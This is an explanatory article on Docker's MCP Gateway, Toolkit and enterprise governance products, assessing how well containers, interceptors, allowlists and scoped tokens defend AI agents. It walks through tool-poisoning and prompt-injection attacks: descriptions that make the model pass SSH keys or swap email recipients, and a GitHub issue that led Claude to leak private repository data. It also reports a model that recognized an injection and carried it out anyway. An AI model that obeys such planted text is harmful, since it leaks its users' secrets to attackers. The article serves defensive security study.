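# Docker's MCP Gateway and Toolkit: running AI agents' tool servers in containers

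## What Docker released and who uses it

The Docker MCP Gateway is an open-source program that runs an AI agent's tools inside containers and relays the agent's calls to them. Docker, the American software company that popularized containers, claims more than 20 million registered developers. It released the gateway in 2025 with a catalog of prepackaged tools and a desktop panel for managing them, and added products for large organizations in 2026.

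An AI agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as reading a file or querying a database, and using each result to choose the next action. The model only produces text, so other software has to perform the actions. The application that the user opens, such as Claude Desktop, Cursor or VS Code, is the client. The tools are in separate programs called tool servers, each of which offers a set of callable functions ("search the web", "create a pull request"). The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is the shared format for communication between clients and tool servers, so a server written once works with any client that supports MCP. *MCP-Eco* (Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model chooses a tool based on its plain-language description and list of inputs. The server's developer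 writes those descriptions.

People usually add a tool server by pasting a few lines into the client's configuration file, including a command that the client runs to start the server. The command is usually npx or uvx. npx downloads a package from npm, the public library of JavaScript code, and runs it immediately; uvx does the same for Python. Neither requires anyone to review the code first. The server runs as the user, so it can read the user's files, open network connections, and read environment variables, where developers often keep passwords and API keys. It can do all this before the agent calls any tools. Docker (2025) called this practice "a dangerous trade-off", while acknowledging that some clients limit which environment variables a server receives. Docker sells a product meant to address this risk, but operating systems do give this kind of access to any program a user launches.

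A container is a process that runs with its own view of files, network and users. Code inside it can access the files that came with it and any folder someone has chosen to share, but not the rest of the user's home directory. It shares the host machine's kernel, the core of the operating system, so it is lighter than a virtual machine but less strongly isolated. A container starts from an image, which packages its files and settings. Downloading an image from a registry such as Docker Hub is called a "pull". Because the image includes its own version of Node.js or Python, containers also make installation easier. Docker promotes this convenience alongside isolation, and it may matter more to many developers.

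Containers restrict what code can do, but some attacks on agents consist only of text. Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. Tool poisoning is prompt injection placed in a tool's name or description. Even a perfectly isolated server can return text that leads the model to misuse another tool, which is one reason to also put a checkpoint between the model and its tools.

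### The Catalog, the Toolkit, the Gateway and profiles

The tool servers come from the MCP Catalog. Local servers are downloaded as images and run as containers on the user's machine. Remote servers, such as those for GitHub, Notion and Linear, run on the provider's infrastructure, so container isolation does not apply to them.

It is not entirely clear how far Docker vouches for the servers in its catalog. In July 2025 the company described two tiers: servers it builds and signs itself, and community-built servers whose build process it does not control. Its current catalog documentation states that Docker builds and signs all the local servers, but its *MCP Toolkit FAQs* claim this for only a majority. According to the FAQs, Docker checks servers from outside by building the code in a throwaway environment and testing that the server starts, works, and can list its tools. Competent malware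 would pass all of these tests. Docker also scans each server, but calls its measures "best-effort" and "not yet exhaustive". A signature proves that an image is the one Docker built, but not that the source code was harmless.

The MCP Toolkit is the part of Docker Desktop where users browse the catalog, choose servers, enter credentials and connect a client. The MCP Gateway starts the chosen servers and presents them to the client as a single server, so the client's configuration needs one entry instead of one for each server. In an interview that Docker published, its engineer Jim Clark calls the gateway "a core piece inside the Toolkit". The gateway also runs without Docker Desktop, on the community edition of Docker.

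A profile is a named set of tool servers, with their settings and permitted tools, that a client connects to. Docker compares the catalog to a library and a profile to a personal bookshelf. In an example from Docker's *Custom MCP Catalogs and Profiles* (2026), a developer keeps one profile for coding, with servers for GitHub and browser automation, and another for planning, with servers for Notion and Atlassian. The developer then turns off every GitHub tool except one that looks up the current user. Docker's reason for removing tools is that their definitions fill the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can consider at once. Removing tools also improves security, because an injected instruction cannot make the agent call a tool it does not have.

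### From the first announcement to the enterprise products

Clark says that engineers at Docker were already wrapping agents' tools in images before MCP existed, and that the protocol "put a name" to the work. On April 22, 2025, Docker (2025) announced its upcoming Catalog and Toolkit, with more than 100 tool servers. The launch partners included Elastic, Grafana Labs, Heroku, Neo4j, New Relic, Pulumi and Stripe. In TechTarget's *Docker plans Model Context Protocol security boost*, the independent analyst Andy Thurai said that almost everyone was rushing to deploy MCP servers and catalogs, and that running the code in isolated containers set Docker apart. He also called Docker's partner ecosystem "still very weak".

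Docker then released a beta version. On July 1 it opened the catalog to outside developers, who propose a server through a public GitHub repository and choose whether to build the image themselves or have Docker build it. On July 9 Docker (2025) released the gateway's source code, aiming to move tool servers from developers' laptops into production systems. That first version could verify image signatures, log calls and scan messages for anything resembling a credential, but users had to turn on each of these features.

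Coleman (2025), in *Your Org, Your Tools*, reported from conversations with Docker's enterprise customers that many wanted tighter control over the tools available to their developers, and that some forbid pulling images directly from Docker Hub. Coleman's October 2025 post showed how to build a private catalog with the tools available then. Docker made custom catalogs and profiles generally available on May 15, 2026. A company can now combine approved public servers and its own internal ones in a single catalog, store it in a registry like any other image, and let staff import it. The catalog alone is closer to a recommendation than a rule, because Docker's May announcement listed controls that restrict staff to approved catalogs as future work.

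On May 12, 2026, Docker launched AI Governance, a central console where administrators set rules for the network addresses, files, credentials and MCP tools that agents may use (Docker, 2026). Docker Sandboxes and the MCP Gateway enforce these rules. The sandboxes are small virtual machines that contain the agent itself, and the gateway handles its tool calls. AI Governance blocks unapproved tool servers by default, and each policy decision produces a record of the user, the time and the rule that applied.

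By November 2026 Docker was also offering the MCP Enterprise Gateway. When an agent makes a call, according to Docker, this version

- confirms who the user is through the company's own sign-in system;
- looks up which servers and tools that user's groups may reach;
- checks the particular call against policy;
- fetches the necessary credentials from the company's secret store;
- passes the call on and records the decision.

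An administrator must approve any unvetted server before it can be used. Administrators can also withdraw a server or a single tool, which removes it from every open session at the next call. Customers can run the product in their own cloud account or on a private cluster with no outside connection. Docker lists a Docker-hosted version as "coming soon".

Administrators write these rules in Cedar, a language for authorization policies, and while enforcement is active the system refuses any governed request that no rule permits. A sample rule in *Securing Agentic AI with Docker AI Governance* (Verma, 2026) permits calls to one named server as long as the tool is marked read-only. Verma acknowledges that the rule is weak because the server supplies the mark. A dishonest server could mark a tool that deletes files as read-only, so an administrator who distrusts a server would do better to permit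 its tools by name. Docker's launch post promised "no bypass path", but Verma describes policy for the MCP activity that Docker's gateway handles. A tool server that a developer starts with npx, outside both the gateway and a sandbox, is not covered.

### How widely people use it

The best-known adoption figure, and the hardest to interpret, is Docker's July 1, 2025 report that the catalog had passed 1 million pulls "in just weeks". A pull is a download of an image, so the figure doesn't measure the number of users. One developer trying out ten servers makes ten pulls, a new version adds another, and an automated test system that starts from a clean machine may download the same image many times a day. A million pulls within a few months of launch does indicate real interest, but they could come from several hundred thousand people or a small fraction of that.

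Docker reported over 100 servers in its catalog in April 2025 and over 200 that October. Its current documentation, which still labels the catalog a beta, puts the number at over 300. Tounoussi and colleagues found 78,302 candidate tool-server projects by June 2026, though they warn that some are false positives. Docker's catalog is less than half a percent of that size. The field is young. Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol*, collected 33,319 MCP-related GitHub repositories that showed some sign of serious development, and almost half of them dated from the first half of 2026.

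Neither of those totals measures how many people run tool servers through Docker. The MCP-Eco dataset could give a somewhat closer estimate. It stores the launch commands from 9,200 entries in public projects' configuration files, so someone could count how many begin with "docker" and how many with "npx". That would still only count configured servers, and Tounoussi and colleagues caution that an entry is not evidence that anyone runs the server.

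In the beta announcement, Docker promised one-click setup for seven clients, including Claude, Cursor, VS Code and Docker's own assistant, Gordon. The enterprise version adds Codex and ChatGPT Enterprise. Any client that supports MCP can connect, so a long list is easy to assemble and is weak evidence of uptake.

Partnerships also extend the catalog's reach. E2B rents out cloud sandboxes in which agents can run code, and on October 23, 2025, Docker (2025) announced that every E2B sandbox would include access to the catalog through the gateway. E2B says setup that used to take tens of minutes to hours now takes seconds. The announcement of access does not establish how many E2B customers use the connection. Sema4.ai, which sells a platform for enterprise agents, is a second named adopter. Holmgren, in *Docker MCP Gateway*, announced that the company had integrated Docker's gateway into its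 platform.

Docker describes two customers of its enterprise gateway without naming them. One is a "global semiconductor manufacturer" that replaced separate configurations across several coding agents with a single approved catalog for thousands of developers. The other is a social platform with hundreds of millions of monthly users, which retired an MCP proxy it had built in-house. Both accounts are plausible, but outsiders can't check them. In October 2026 Uber, which had grown to hundreds of MCP servers, described a gateway it had designed itself instead of buying one.

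Docker has many competitors. Agent Security Index's *17 MCP gateways and scanners* (2026) lists gateways and programs that check tool servers for poisoned descriptions, and 12 of the 17 are at least partly open source. The same directory's *The best open-source MCP gateways in 2026* (2026) compares the open-source gateways using GitHub figures from November 2, 2026.

| Gateway | GitHub stars | Latest release | Best fit, according to Agent Security Index |
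| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| agentgateway | 5,878 | v1.7.0, October 27, 2026 | Standalone routing of MCP, agent-to-agent and model traffic |
| ContextForge (IBM) | 4,741 | v1.1.0, October 20, 2026 | A registry that joins MCP servers with other APIs |
| Docker MCP Gateway | 1,620 | v0.44.3, October 26, 2026 | Tool servers in containers |
| Obot | 1,149 | v0.27.0, October 20, 2026 | A self-hosted governance platform |
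| Microsoft MCP Gateway | 903 | v1.0.0, October 14, 2026 | Kubernetes clusters |
| Lasso MCP Gateway | 397 | v1.2.0, January 21, 2026 | A local proxy that masks secrets |
| Red Hat MCP Gateway | 108 | v1.0.2, October 16, 2026 | Red Hat's OpenShift platform |

The comparison also includes Kong, which has 44,347 stars but is a much older and broader project. Docker's gateway has a little over a quarter of agentgateway's stars, but recent versions of Docker Desktop come with the command already installed, according to the package page for Docker's *mcp gateway*, so a person can use it daily without ever visiting its GitHub page. Stars therefore probably understate Docker's share, though no public figures show by how much. Docker was still updating the gateway in late October 2026, while Lasso had released nothing since January.

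## A malicious tool server inside a container

A client starts Docker's gateway with the command `docker mcp gateway run`, followed by the name of a profile, and then sends it every tool call. Suppose the profile contains a server for Docker Hub, and the model wants to look up an image there. Docker describes this sequence:

1. The client sends the gateway the tool's name and the model's arguments.
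2. The gateway finds the server that offers the tool.
3. If that server isn't already running, the gateway starts it in a container.
4. The gateway supplies any credentials the server needs and applies the security restrictions.
5. The gateway forwards the request, and the server does the work, here by querying Docker Hub.
6. The result goes back through the gateway to the client, which gives it to the model.

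The gateway then removes the container, along with any files a malicious server left in it, unless the user has chosen the `--long-lived` option for servers that must keep state between calls.

Collabnix's *Running MCP Gateway in a Docker container*, a guide on a community site, includes a July 2025 log of the command that started a Docker Hub server. The command gave the server one CPU and 2 GB of memory, and shared none of the user's folders. The no-new-privileges setting prevented processes in the container from gaining more rights than they started with. The container joined Docker's ordinary "bridge" network, which can reach the internet, and received a Docker Hub access token as an environment variable.

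Docker (2026) advertises the gateway as a way to keep secrets out of environment variables, but the log only partly supports this. The developer no longer has to keep the token in their own environment, where every program they launch could read it. Inside the container, though, the token was still in an environment variable, at least in 2025. The benefit is that the Docker Hub server receives none of the developer's tokens except its own.

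### The controls and their defaults

Most of the defaults below come from Docker's current list of gateway options and its guide to the Toolkit. The entry on environment variables comes from Docker's *Securing MCP Servers*, the project's security document, and the entry on privileges comes from the Collabnix log.

| Control | Default |
| --- | --- |
| CPU | 1 per server |
| Memory | 2 GB per server |
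| User's files | No access until the user grants a folder |
| User's environment variables | No access unless the user configures it |
| Extra privileges | Processes cannot gain them |
| Scanning calls for secrets | On |
| Logging calls | On |
| Checking image signatures | Unclear; off when the gateway itself runs in a container |
| Blocking network access | Off |

Docker's own documents conflict on network access. In its introduction to the gateway, Docker promises restricted network access. In one passage of the security document, it proposes that it "should" list the hosts each server needs and forbid all others, but in a later passage it treats this as already in force. The best evidence is the list of options, which suggests that blocking is off by default. Docker prints "true" beside the features that are on by default, such as secret scanning, and nothing beside `--block-network`.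 The 2025 log, which shows an ordinary bridge network, fits that reading, so a user who wants the block has to turn it on.

Even with the option on, the gateway blocks only "forbidden" destinations, so the protection depends on how narrowly someone has defined the permitted ones. The gateway's record for each server has fields for allowed hosts and for disabling the network, according to Miggo's *CVE 2026 55887*, which describes a since-patched flaw that let an image's label override the container limits.

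A malicious server on an open network can also reach services on the developer's own machine. ToolHive, a different product for running tool servers in containers, changed its defaults in March 2026 because servers could do this through Docker's special host addresses. Coveralls (2026) reproduces the explanation from ToolHive's developers. The setup that Collabnix logged used the same kind of network, so it probably had the same weakness, but nobody appears to have published a test of Docker's gateway for this.

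The default for signature checking is less clear. Docker lists no default for that option either, which suggests that it is off. But Docker's *Releases* records a September 2025 change that turned the check off by default "when running in a container", which would make little sense if it were already off everywhere. Anyone relying on the check should set `--verify-signatures` explicitly.

Other controls apply before the image reaches the user. Docker includes a software bill of materials, a list of the image's components, with each catalog image that it builds and signs. Since December 2025 it has also tied each build to one Git commit, an exact version of the source code with an identifier computed from its contents (Docker (2025)). This fixes the source code for the build, whereas a branch name such as "main" can later point to different code. Every night an automated job looks for newer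 commits and proposes updates, which two AI coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, review for risky or malicious behavior.

The code under review could itself contain a prompt injection aimed at the AI reviewers. Docker therefore runs the reviewers in containers with a read-only copy of the code, no direct internet access and no credentials. A fooled reviewer could still wrongly approve an update. In the December 2025 design, a critical finding blocks an update, while high and medium findings only produce warnings. Docker's staff were still reading the reports, though the company hoped to eventually approve most updates automatically. The reviews had found logic errors with security implications, but nothing malicious.

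### Five attacks Docker planned for

The security document analyzes five attacks by a malicious server. It dates from around Docker Desktop 4.43, and the current version in November 2026 was 4.99, so some of the document's plans may have changed.

One example is a server with a hidden bitcoin miner. The document suggests limiting such a server to half a CPU and 256 MB of memory, but the current defaults allow one CPU and 2 GB. A miner could keep that CPU busy while its container was running, but it couldn't monopolize the machine. Docker also relies on network restrictions to block the miner from reaching its mining pool, but these are off by default.

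Containers protect much better against file snooping. In Docker's example, a server advertises a harmless tool for listing files but searches the disk for SSH keys and `.env` files, where developers often keep passwords. If the user starts this server with npx, it can read anything the user can. In a container with no shared folders, it finds only the files that came with its image, but if the user grants it a project folder, it can read every secret in that folder. Docker says it gives read-only access to tools that their developers mark as read-only. A dishonest developer can leave the mark off and keep write access to whatever the user shared.

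The design defends against a server that steals secrets by withholding the user's environment variables, scanning calls, and cutting off the network. The scanner looks for text resembling a credential in the arguments sent to a tool and the result it returns. If it finds any, the gateway blocks the call and returns an error. But the scanner checks only traffic between the gateway and the server, so if the network is open, a server can send its own access token straight to an attacker.

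Credentials can also leak from the software that manages them, even without a malicious tool server. In February 2026, Zero Day Initiative's *Docker Desktop MCP Server Cleartext Storage of Sensitive Information Vulnerability* (2026) disclosed that Docker Desktop's MCP configuration had stored sensitive information in plain text, where an attacker already running code on the machine could read it. That October, Docker fixed another flaw that could write third-party API keys and access tokens unencrypted to Docker Desktop's logs and diagnostic files. Docker advised users to delete or clean any copies of those files they had kept or shared (Releasebot, *Docker Release Notes*, 2026).

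The remaining two attacks concern the text that a server gives the model. In one, a tool's description instructs the model to use it for any request involving passwords. In the other, a server passes review and later adds a malicious tool. Docker's answer to both is to freeze the descriptions and the list of tools when it builds the image, and have the gateway reject later changes. The security document first raises this as a possible solution, noting that about 10% of servers legitimately change their tools depending on their configuration. It later describes the freeze as something the gateway already guarantees.

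That guarantee is doubtful. Docker's current list of options has no setting for it, and its March 2026 README lists automatic discovery of tools from running servers as a feature. In the 2025 log, the gateway requests a list of tools from a running server. A user can permit tools by name in a profile, which should keep out a new tool with a new name, but this would not stop a server from rewriting the description of a permitted tool.

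### mcp-remote and postmark-mcp

mcp-remote is a small program that connects clients built for local tool servers to remote ones. A 2025 flaw in it, CVE-2025-6514, allowed a malicious remote server to run commands on the user's machine. Docker's *MCP Horror Stories* puts attacks of this type first in its list of MCP's security problems. They exploit the step in which a server tells the client where the user should sign in. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When MCP Servers Attack*, explain that an attacker can put a command where the sign-in address should be, and a client that fails to check it may execute the command.

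A container would have confined most of the damage. If mcp-remote had run under the gateway's default limits, the attacker's command would have run inside the container, without access to the user's SSH keys, documents or other credentials. The attacker could still have taken any token in that container and used its network connection, but this would have been much less harmful than controlling a developer's account on their own computer.

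A container would have done almost nothing to stop postmark-mcp, a malicious package exposed in September 2025 that impersonated a tool server for the email service Postmark. According to Docker, one added line of code sent the attacker a blind copy of every outgoing email.

To send email, such a server needs a credential for the email service and a network connection to it, and the user has good reason to grant both. The attack doesn't require the user's files or much computing power. Blocking network access to everything except the email service would not help, because the extra recipient is part of an ordinary request to that service. The gateway's log would also look normal, showing the recipients the model chose, because the server adds the attacker's address after receiving the call.

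Code review is more likely to catch this. Docker cites postmark-mcp as a reason to examine what a server does instead of only scanning it for known flaws, and a review of the changes between two commits would show a reviewer the added line. Building from the source repository also keeps out a backdoor that exists only in a published package. However, Docker has not published a test of how often its reviewers catch planted backdoors, and a reviewer could mistake one extra email recipient for a legitimate feature.

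### Where isolation runs out

Because containers share a kernel, a kernel flaw can let a malicious server escape its container. Docker Desktop runs containers inside a virtual machine, which adds a barrier between them and the user's own operating system. Docker Engine on Linux normally lacks this barrier. Such flaws need regular fixes. Docker Desktop updates in October and November 2026 fixed one that let a container corrupt the virtual machine's network stack and another that let containers on some Windows setups bypass a communication restriction.

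Isolation also depends on the settings used to start the container. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a malicious developer who supplies a `docker run` command that shares the computer's entire disk with the container. A user who pastes it into a client's configuration gives the server access to all their files, even though it runs in a container. The gateway normally avoids this risk by assembling the command itself.

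None of these limits apply to remote servers. Docker's enterprise gateway can check and record calls to them, but it can't control what the servers do with the data they receive. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) cites a survey of 7,973 remote servers, 40.55% of which required no authentication.

### How common bad servers are

Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, collected 67,057 tool servers from six public registries in June and July 2025. Their scanner extracted tools from only about 31,000 of these servers, in four of the registries. It flagged 833 of them, about 2.7%, as vulnerable and 18 as having suspicious tool descriptions. The percentage is approximate because some servers appear in more than one registry.

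A vulnerable server is usually the work of a careless developer. A typical one passes text chosen by the model directly to a function that executes it as code. Li and Gao checked 41 flagged servers by hand and found 4 false alarms. Most of the 18 servers with suspicious descriptions were demonstrations of attacks, some built for teaching. Several others had descriptions that contained instructions to use another tool afterwards, which can go wrong if two tools have the same name.

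The scan does not show that malicious servers are rare. The scanner searched descriptions for phrases such as "ignore previous instruction" and for attention-grabbing labels, so it would miss a subtler instruction. It also looked for accidental coding flaws, but the line that copied emails in postmark-mcp was deliberate.

Docker's figures are much higher than Li and Gao's. InfoQ (2025) reported the company's claim that over 43% of MCP tools had command injection flaws, which let an attacker slip commands into a tool's input, and that a third allowed unrestricted network access. Part of the gap may come from what each counted as a flaw, and Li and Gao's scanner missed tools that servers add dynamically. Still, the gap is very large, and Docker sells a remedy. Li and Gao's estimate is better because they publish their method and error rate.

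They also found ways for an attacker to take over a trusted server. In 516 registry entries, the link led to a GitHub account name that its owner had deleted or abandoned, so anyone could register the name and publish new code there. Pinning builds to a commit protects against a sudden swap, because the replacement code would have a different identifier. If Docker's nightly job then proposed the attacker's code as an update, the review would have to catch it.

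Zhao and colleagues divided a tool server into its parts, identified 12 categories of attack a malicious server can carry out, and built working examples of each. Some run as soon as the server starts, before the model has called any tool. The attacks worked against a range of clients and models, and the researchers could generate large numbers of malicious servers at almost no cost. Existing scanners did not detect them reliably, so it makes sense to limit what a server can do even after it has passed a scan.

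### Poisoned tool descriptions

Li and Gao's experiments show how a poisoned description can get around a container's file restrictions. In their example, a tool for adding two numbers has an extra input called "sidenote", and the description instructs the model to fill it with the user's private SSH key. The model reads the key file through the client's own file-reading tool, which runs outside the container, and then passes the contents to the server as an argument, so the server gets the key without opening the file itself.

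Attacks that misuse the client's built-in tools in this way succeeded every time in Cursor with Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 20% of the time in Windsurf with GPT-4o. The researchers ran each combination only five times, so the percentages are rough. Fake error messages asking for the missing "sidenote" worked at least as well in most cases. Docker's scanner would have a real chance of stopping this theft, because a private key has a recognizable format and would pass through the gateway, but a confidential business plan would be much harder to recognize.

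A malicious description can even affect another server's tools. Li and Gao wrote one that instructed the model to replace the recipient whenever it used a separate, legitimate tool for sending email. The model usually followed this instruction, without calling the malicious tool. Another post in Docker's series on MCP attacks describes a similar demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs. A tool that offered a fact of the day looked harmless when the user installed it, but its server later changed the description to get the agent to send the user's WhatsApp history to an attacker. Putting the two servers in separate containers would not prevent this, because the model reads both servers' descriptions together.

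In a November 2026 paper, Shaikh and Montaruli tested newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They combined 18 models with 45 attacks and 12 setups (11 agent frameworks and a direct connection to OpenAI's API). The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of tests, counting every case in which the agent issued the attacker's tool call. The researchers confirmed that a secret reached their test server in 12.1% of those successes, or a little under 3% of all tests.

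The choice of model mattered much more than the choice of framework. Attack success rates ranged from 0.4% with Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% with Amazon Nova Pro, while the rates for nine of the frameworks fell between 23% and 26%. None of the 12 setups had a deliberate defense against poisoned descriptions, though two blocked some attacks by accident. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes identified an attack as a prompt injection and then carried it out anyway.

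The researchers also tried scanning tool descriptions for suspicious patterns, one of the protections that Docker's security document proposes. Their scanner rejected 20 of the 45 attacks and 7.2% of harmless descriptions. Docker suggests using a language model to scan, which might do better, but some of the attacks put nothing suspicious in the description. They hide the instruction in the result that a tool returns, after any build-time check has finished.

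## A prompt injection hidden in a GitHub issue

An honest tool server can also do harm if an attacker's text reaches the model through it. GitHub stores software projects in repositories, which can be public or private. On most public repositories, anyone can open an issue, which is a bug report or a request. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) showed how a stranger could use an issue to obtain private data. Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, researchers at the security company, set up a public repository with a Pacman game and several private ones with personal information about the owner. They connected Claude Desktop to GitHub's official tool server, and the attack went as follows:

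1. The attacker opened an issue on the Pacman repository, complaining that its author deserved more recognition. It asked for a new chapter about the author in the README, the file that introduces a project, based on the READMEs of all the author's other repositories. It added that the author "does not care about privacy".
2. The user asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues and address them.
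3. The agent read the issue and followed it into the private repositories.
4. The agent opened a pull request, a proposed change to the code, on the public repository. It contained what the agent had found, and anyone could read it.

The pull request revealed the name of a private project, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America. By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, so an attentive user could have stopped the attack. But Invariant Labs notes that many people choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

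The user had told the agent to address the issues, so it was supposed to act on what strangers wrote. The model failed to recognize that this request, unlike an ordinary bug report, went against the user's interests. Some newer models may do better, as Claude Fable 5 did against the malicious tool servers in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests.

The attack was a demonstration on repositories that the researchers had prepared, and neither their account nor Docker's names a real victim. Docker retold it in August 2025 in its series on MCP attacks, which it says covers "real incidents" in which hackers broke into companies.

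### Why a container does not help

Running GitHub's tool server in a container would not have stopped this attack. The private data was on GitHub's computers, and the server reached it with a token that the user had supplied for that purpose. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* reports that the attack used no bug in the server, which acts with the rights of the user's account. As with postmark-mcp, a network block would not have helped, because the data left through the service that the server needed to reach. Docker's scan for credentials would not have recognized a salary. GitHub (2025) added a similar scan to its own remote server that August, for calls involving public repositories, but it would also miss a salary.

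Simon Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* attributes the theft to a "lethal trifecta": the agent can access private data, read text that an attacker can write, and send information out. Removing any one of these prevents the theft, and the available defenses differ mainly in which one they remove.

### Interceptors

Docker's main defense is the interceptor, a user-supplied check that the gateway runs before or after a tool call. A "before" interceptor receives the tool's name and the model's arguments. The gateway makes the call unless the interceptor returns a response, in which case it skips the call and passes that response to the client in place of a real result. An "after" interceptor also receives the tool's result and can edit it before the model reads it.

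An interceptor can take three forms, according to Docker:

- A script, which receives the call as structured text. Docker recommends scripts for quick checks and simple blocking rules.
- A container, which isolates the checking code and suits slower or more complex analysis.
- A web service, which the gateway contacts over HTTP. This suits companies that already have a policy engine or a central audit log.

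Interceptors can inspect only the traffic that passes through the gateway. That traffic does not include the user's original request, so an interceptor cannot check whether the user wanted the agent to open a private repository. It also does not include anything the agent does with the client's built-in tools, such as reading a local file. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) considers the application that contains the model an especially effective place for checks, because checks there can examine what the agent is trying to do before the action happens.

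An "after" interceptor could try to find and remove the malicious instructions in an issue. This is hard because the Pacman issue looks like an ordinary request, written in plain English. Invariant Labs says many off-the-shelf injection detectors miss it. Docker calls detecting malicious prompts "nearly impossible" and tries to block their consequences instead.

### Docker's test of the one-repository rule

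The script in Docker's demonstration, `cross-repo-blocker.sh`, runs before every GitHub call. When the agent first uses a repository, the script records that repository's name in a file. If a later call names a different repository, the script returns an error and the gateway doesn't make the call. A second script logs the response after each call and flags sensitive data. Invariant Labs had already proposed the same rule, one repository per session, as a policy for its own security product.

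Docker tested the rule with a scripted client that made two calls. The first read a file from `testuser/public-repo`, and the interceptor script allowed it and locked the session to that repository. The second tried to read a file from `testuser/private-repo`, and the interceptor script blocked it. Docker says the demonstration "proves" interceptors prevent the Invariant Labs attack.

The test shows that the script can compare two repository names and block the second call. It used a client that made two fixed calls, with no language model and no malicious issue. A real agent that receives an error may try another route, especially if the injected text tells it to, and the test doesn't show whether any other route works. Docker's own table of the attack lists the prompt injection as allowed, with the comment "Cannot detect at this stage". After the block, the agent is still following the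 attacker's instructions and can still use every tool that the rule permits.

### Limits of the rule

The rule would probably have stopped the theft as Invariant Labs carried it out, because the agent had to read files in other repositories. But Docker lists no default interceptor among the gateway's options, so someone who installs the Toolkit and connects a GitHub account does not get this protection without setting it up. In the mid-2025 design, the gateway ignored an interceptor script's exit status and treated empty output as permission to continue, so a script that crashed without producing any output would probably have let the call through.

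The rule also blocks legitimate tasks that involve two repositories, such as fixing a bug in a library and then updating the application that uses it, or moving an issue from one repository to another. Invariant Labs says that its version of the rule keeps "full functionality within authorized boundaries", but those boundaries are too narrow for these tasks. Developers who want an agent to do them would need someone to maintain a list of repositories that may be used together.

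Calls that name no repository need separate handling because the script has no name to compare. In Docker's account of the attack, the agent calls a tool that lists the user's repositories, and the malicious issue contained a request for such a list. The list can include the names of private projects. If the script allows the call, the agent can publish those names in the public repository without breaking the rule. A search across the whole account could leak more, because it may return lines of private code. The script could refuse all such calls, but then the agent could no longer run legitimate searches across the account.

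Someone also has to define a session by deciding when the lock expires and whether two clients share it. Docker's setup keeps the lock in a shared storage volume and lets several clients connect to the same gateway. If the lock never expires, the developer's next conversation starts with the wrong repository locked in.

Even a perfect version of the rule covers only GitHub. If the same profile includes a server for Notion, an agent following injected instructions could read the user's notes there and publish them in the public repository. The agent could also sabotage the public repository, for example by proposing a change with a hidden security flaw.

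### Narrower permissions

A more dependable way to protect private repositories is to give the agent a credential that cannot open them. GitHub then refuses any request for them, regardless of what the model has read or which client or gateway it uses. Personal access tokens often open every repository the user can reach. Docker's August post recommends replacing them with OAuth, which has the user approve an application's access on a sign-in page. According to the post, OAuth tokens "can be limited to specific repositories".

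GitHub's documentation contradicts this for ordinary OAuth apps. These apps request broad permissions called scopes, and GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps* lists none that can be limited to individual repositories. The `repo` scope gives full access to public and private repositories. An app that only needs to read the contents of a private repository must still request `repo`, which also lets it edit them. The `public_repo` scope covers only public repositories.

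Docker's claim about specific repositories appears to be wrong for its own tool, because Docker's sign-in command describes its target as an "OAuth app" and has an option for choosing scopes. GitHub Apps, a newer kind of integration, give users more control over which repositories an application can reach, and can request read-only access. GitHub also offers fine-grained personal access tokens, which a user can restrict to chosen repositories. Despite Docker's advice, one of these tokens would be safer for this purpose than an OAuth token with the `repo` scope.

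Limiting the agent to the `public_repo` scope would have stopped the Pacman attack. A developer who uses an agent only for open-source work loses nothing by choosing this scope. But it still lets the agent write to all of the user's public repositories, and it doesn't work for someone who needs help with private code.

### Fewer tools and less untrusted text

The list of permitted tools in a Docker profile is an allowlist. Users can also set one with the gateway's `--tools` option, and GitHub (2025) added a similar setting to its own server that December. GitHub presents it mainly as a way to save space in the context window, because loading only 3 to 10 of the most used tools takes roughly 60–90% less space than loading the default groups.

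An allowlist containing only tools that read from GitHub would have stopped the attack by preventing the agent from opening the pull request. It would also have blocked the task, because the user had asked the agent to address the issues, which normally means proposing changes. Even one writing tool may be enough for a leak. One of Docker's code examples permits only `add_issue_comment`, and a comment on a public issue is as visible as a pull request. Allowlists also work by tool name, so an agent allowed to read files in the Pacman repository can read files in any repository that the token can open.

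Docker's *MCP Security* (2025) recommends combining allowlists with interceptors and output filtering, which makes more sense than relying on any one of them. It also offers signature checks and call logging as safeguards against prompt injection, but neither would have stopped this attack. GitHub's server would have passed a signature check, and a log would only have helped the user find out afterwards what had leaked.

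GitHub's December update is also meant to keep hostile text away from the model. Its server now removes invisible characters and hidden text from issues by default, but the text of the Pacman issue was visible. An optional "lockdown mode" withholds text written by anyone who lacks permission to change the repository. This would exclude the attacker's issue, but also every bug report from an ordinary user, and those reports are the reason many public projects would have an agent read issues. GitHub's list of affected tools covers reading a single issue and its comments but doesn't mention the tool that lists issues. In Docker's account, the agent called that tool first, so the protection may have been incomplete at launch.

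### Dynamic MCP

Allowlists and small profiles depend on the agent's tools staying fixed. In November 2025, Docker released Dynamic MCP, a gateway mode in which the agent searches the catalog and adds tool servers during a conversation (Docker, 2025). Docker wanted to spare users from editing configuration files and to keep unused tool definitions out of the context window.

The gateway gives the agent a few management tools alongside the servers in the user's profile. The agent can search the catalog by name or description with `mcp-find` and add a server with `mcp-add`. The gateway then downloads and starts the server, and the agent can use its tools without a restart. The gateway can also keep a new server's tools out of the model's context until the agent looks for them, in which case the agent runs them by name through `mcp-exec`. An experimental tool, `code-mode`, lets the agent write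 JavaScript that combines several tools and runs in a sandbox, though Docker warns that it is not yet reliable.

Docker's *Dynamic MCP* labels the whole feature experimental, but it is on by default for clients connected through the Toolkit. Added servers last only for the session. Users can turn the feature off with `docker mcp feature disable dynamic-tools`. It is off by default when someone starts the gateway with an explicit `--servers` list. Docker did this in its GitHub demonstration, so the demonstration did not cover an agent that could add servers.

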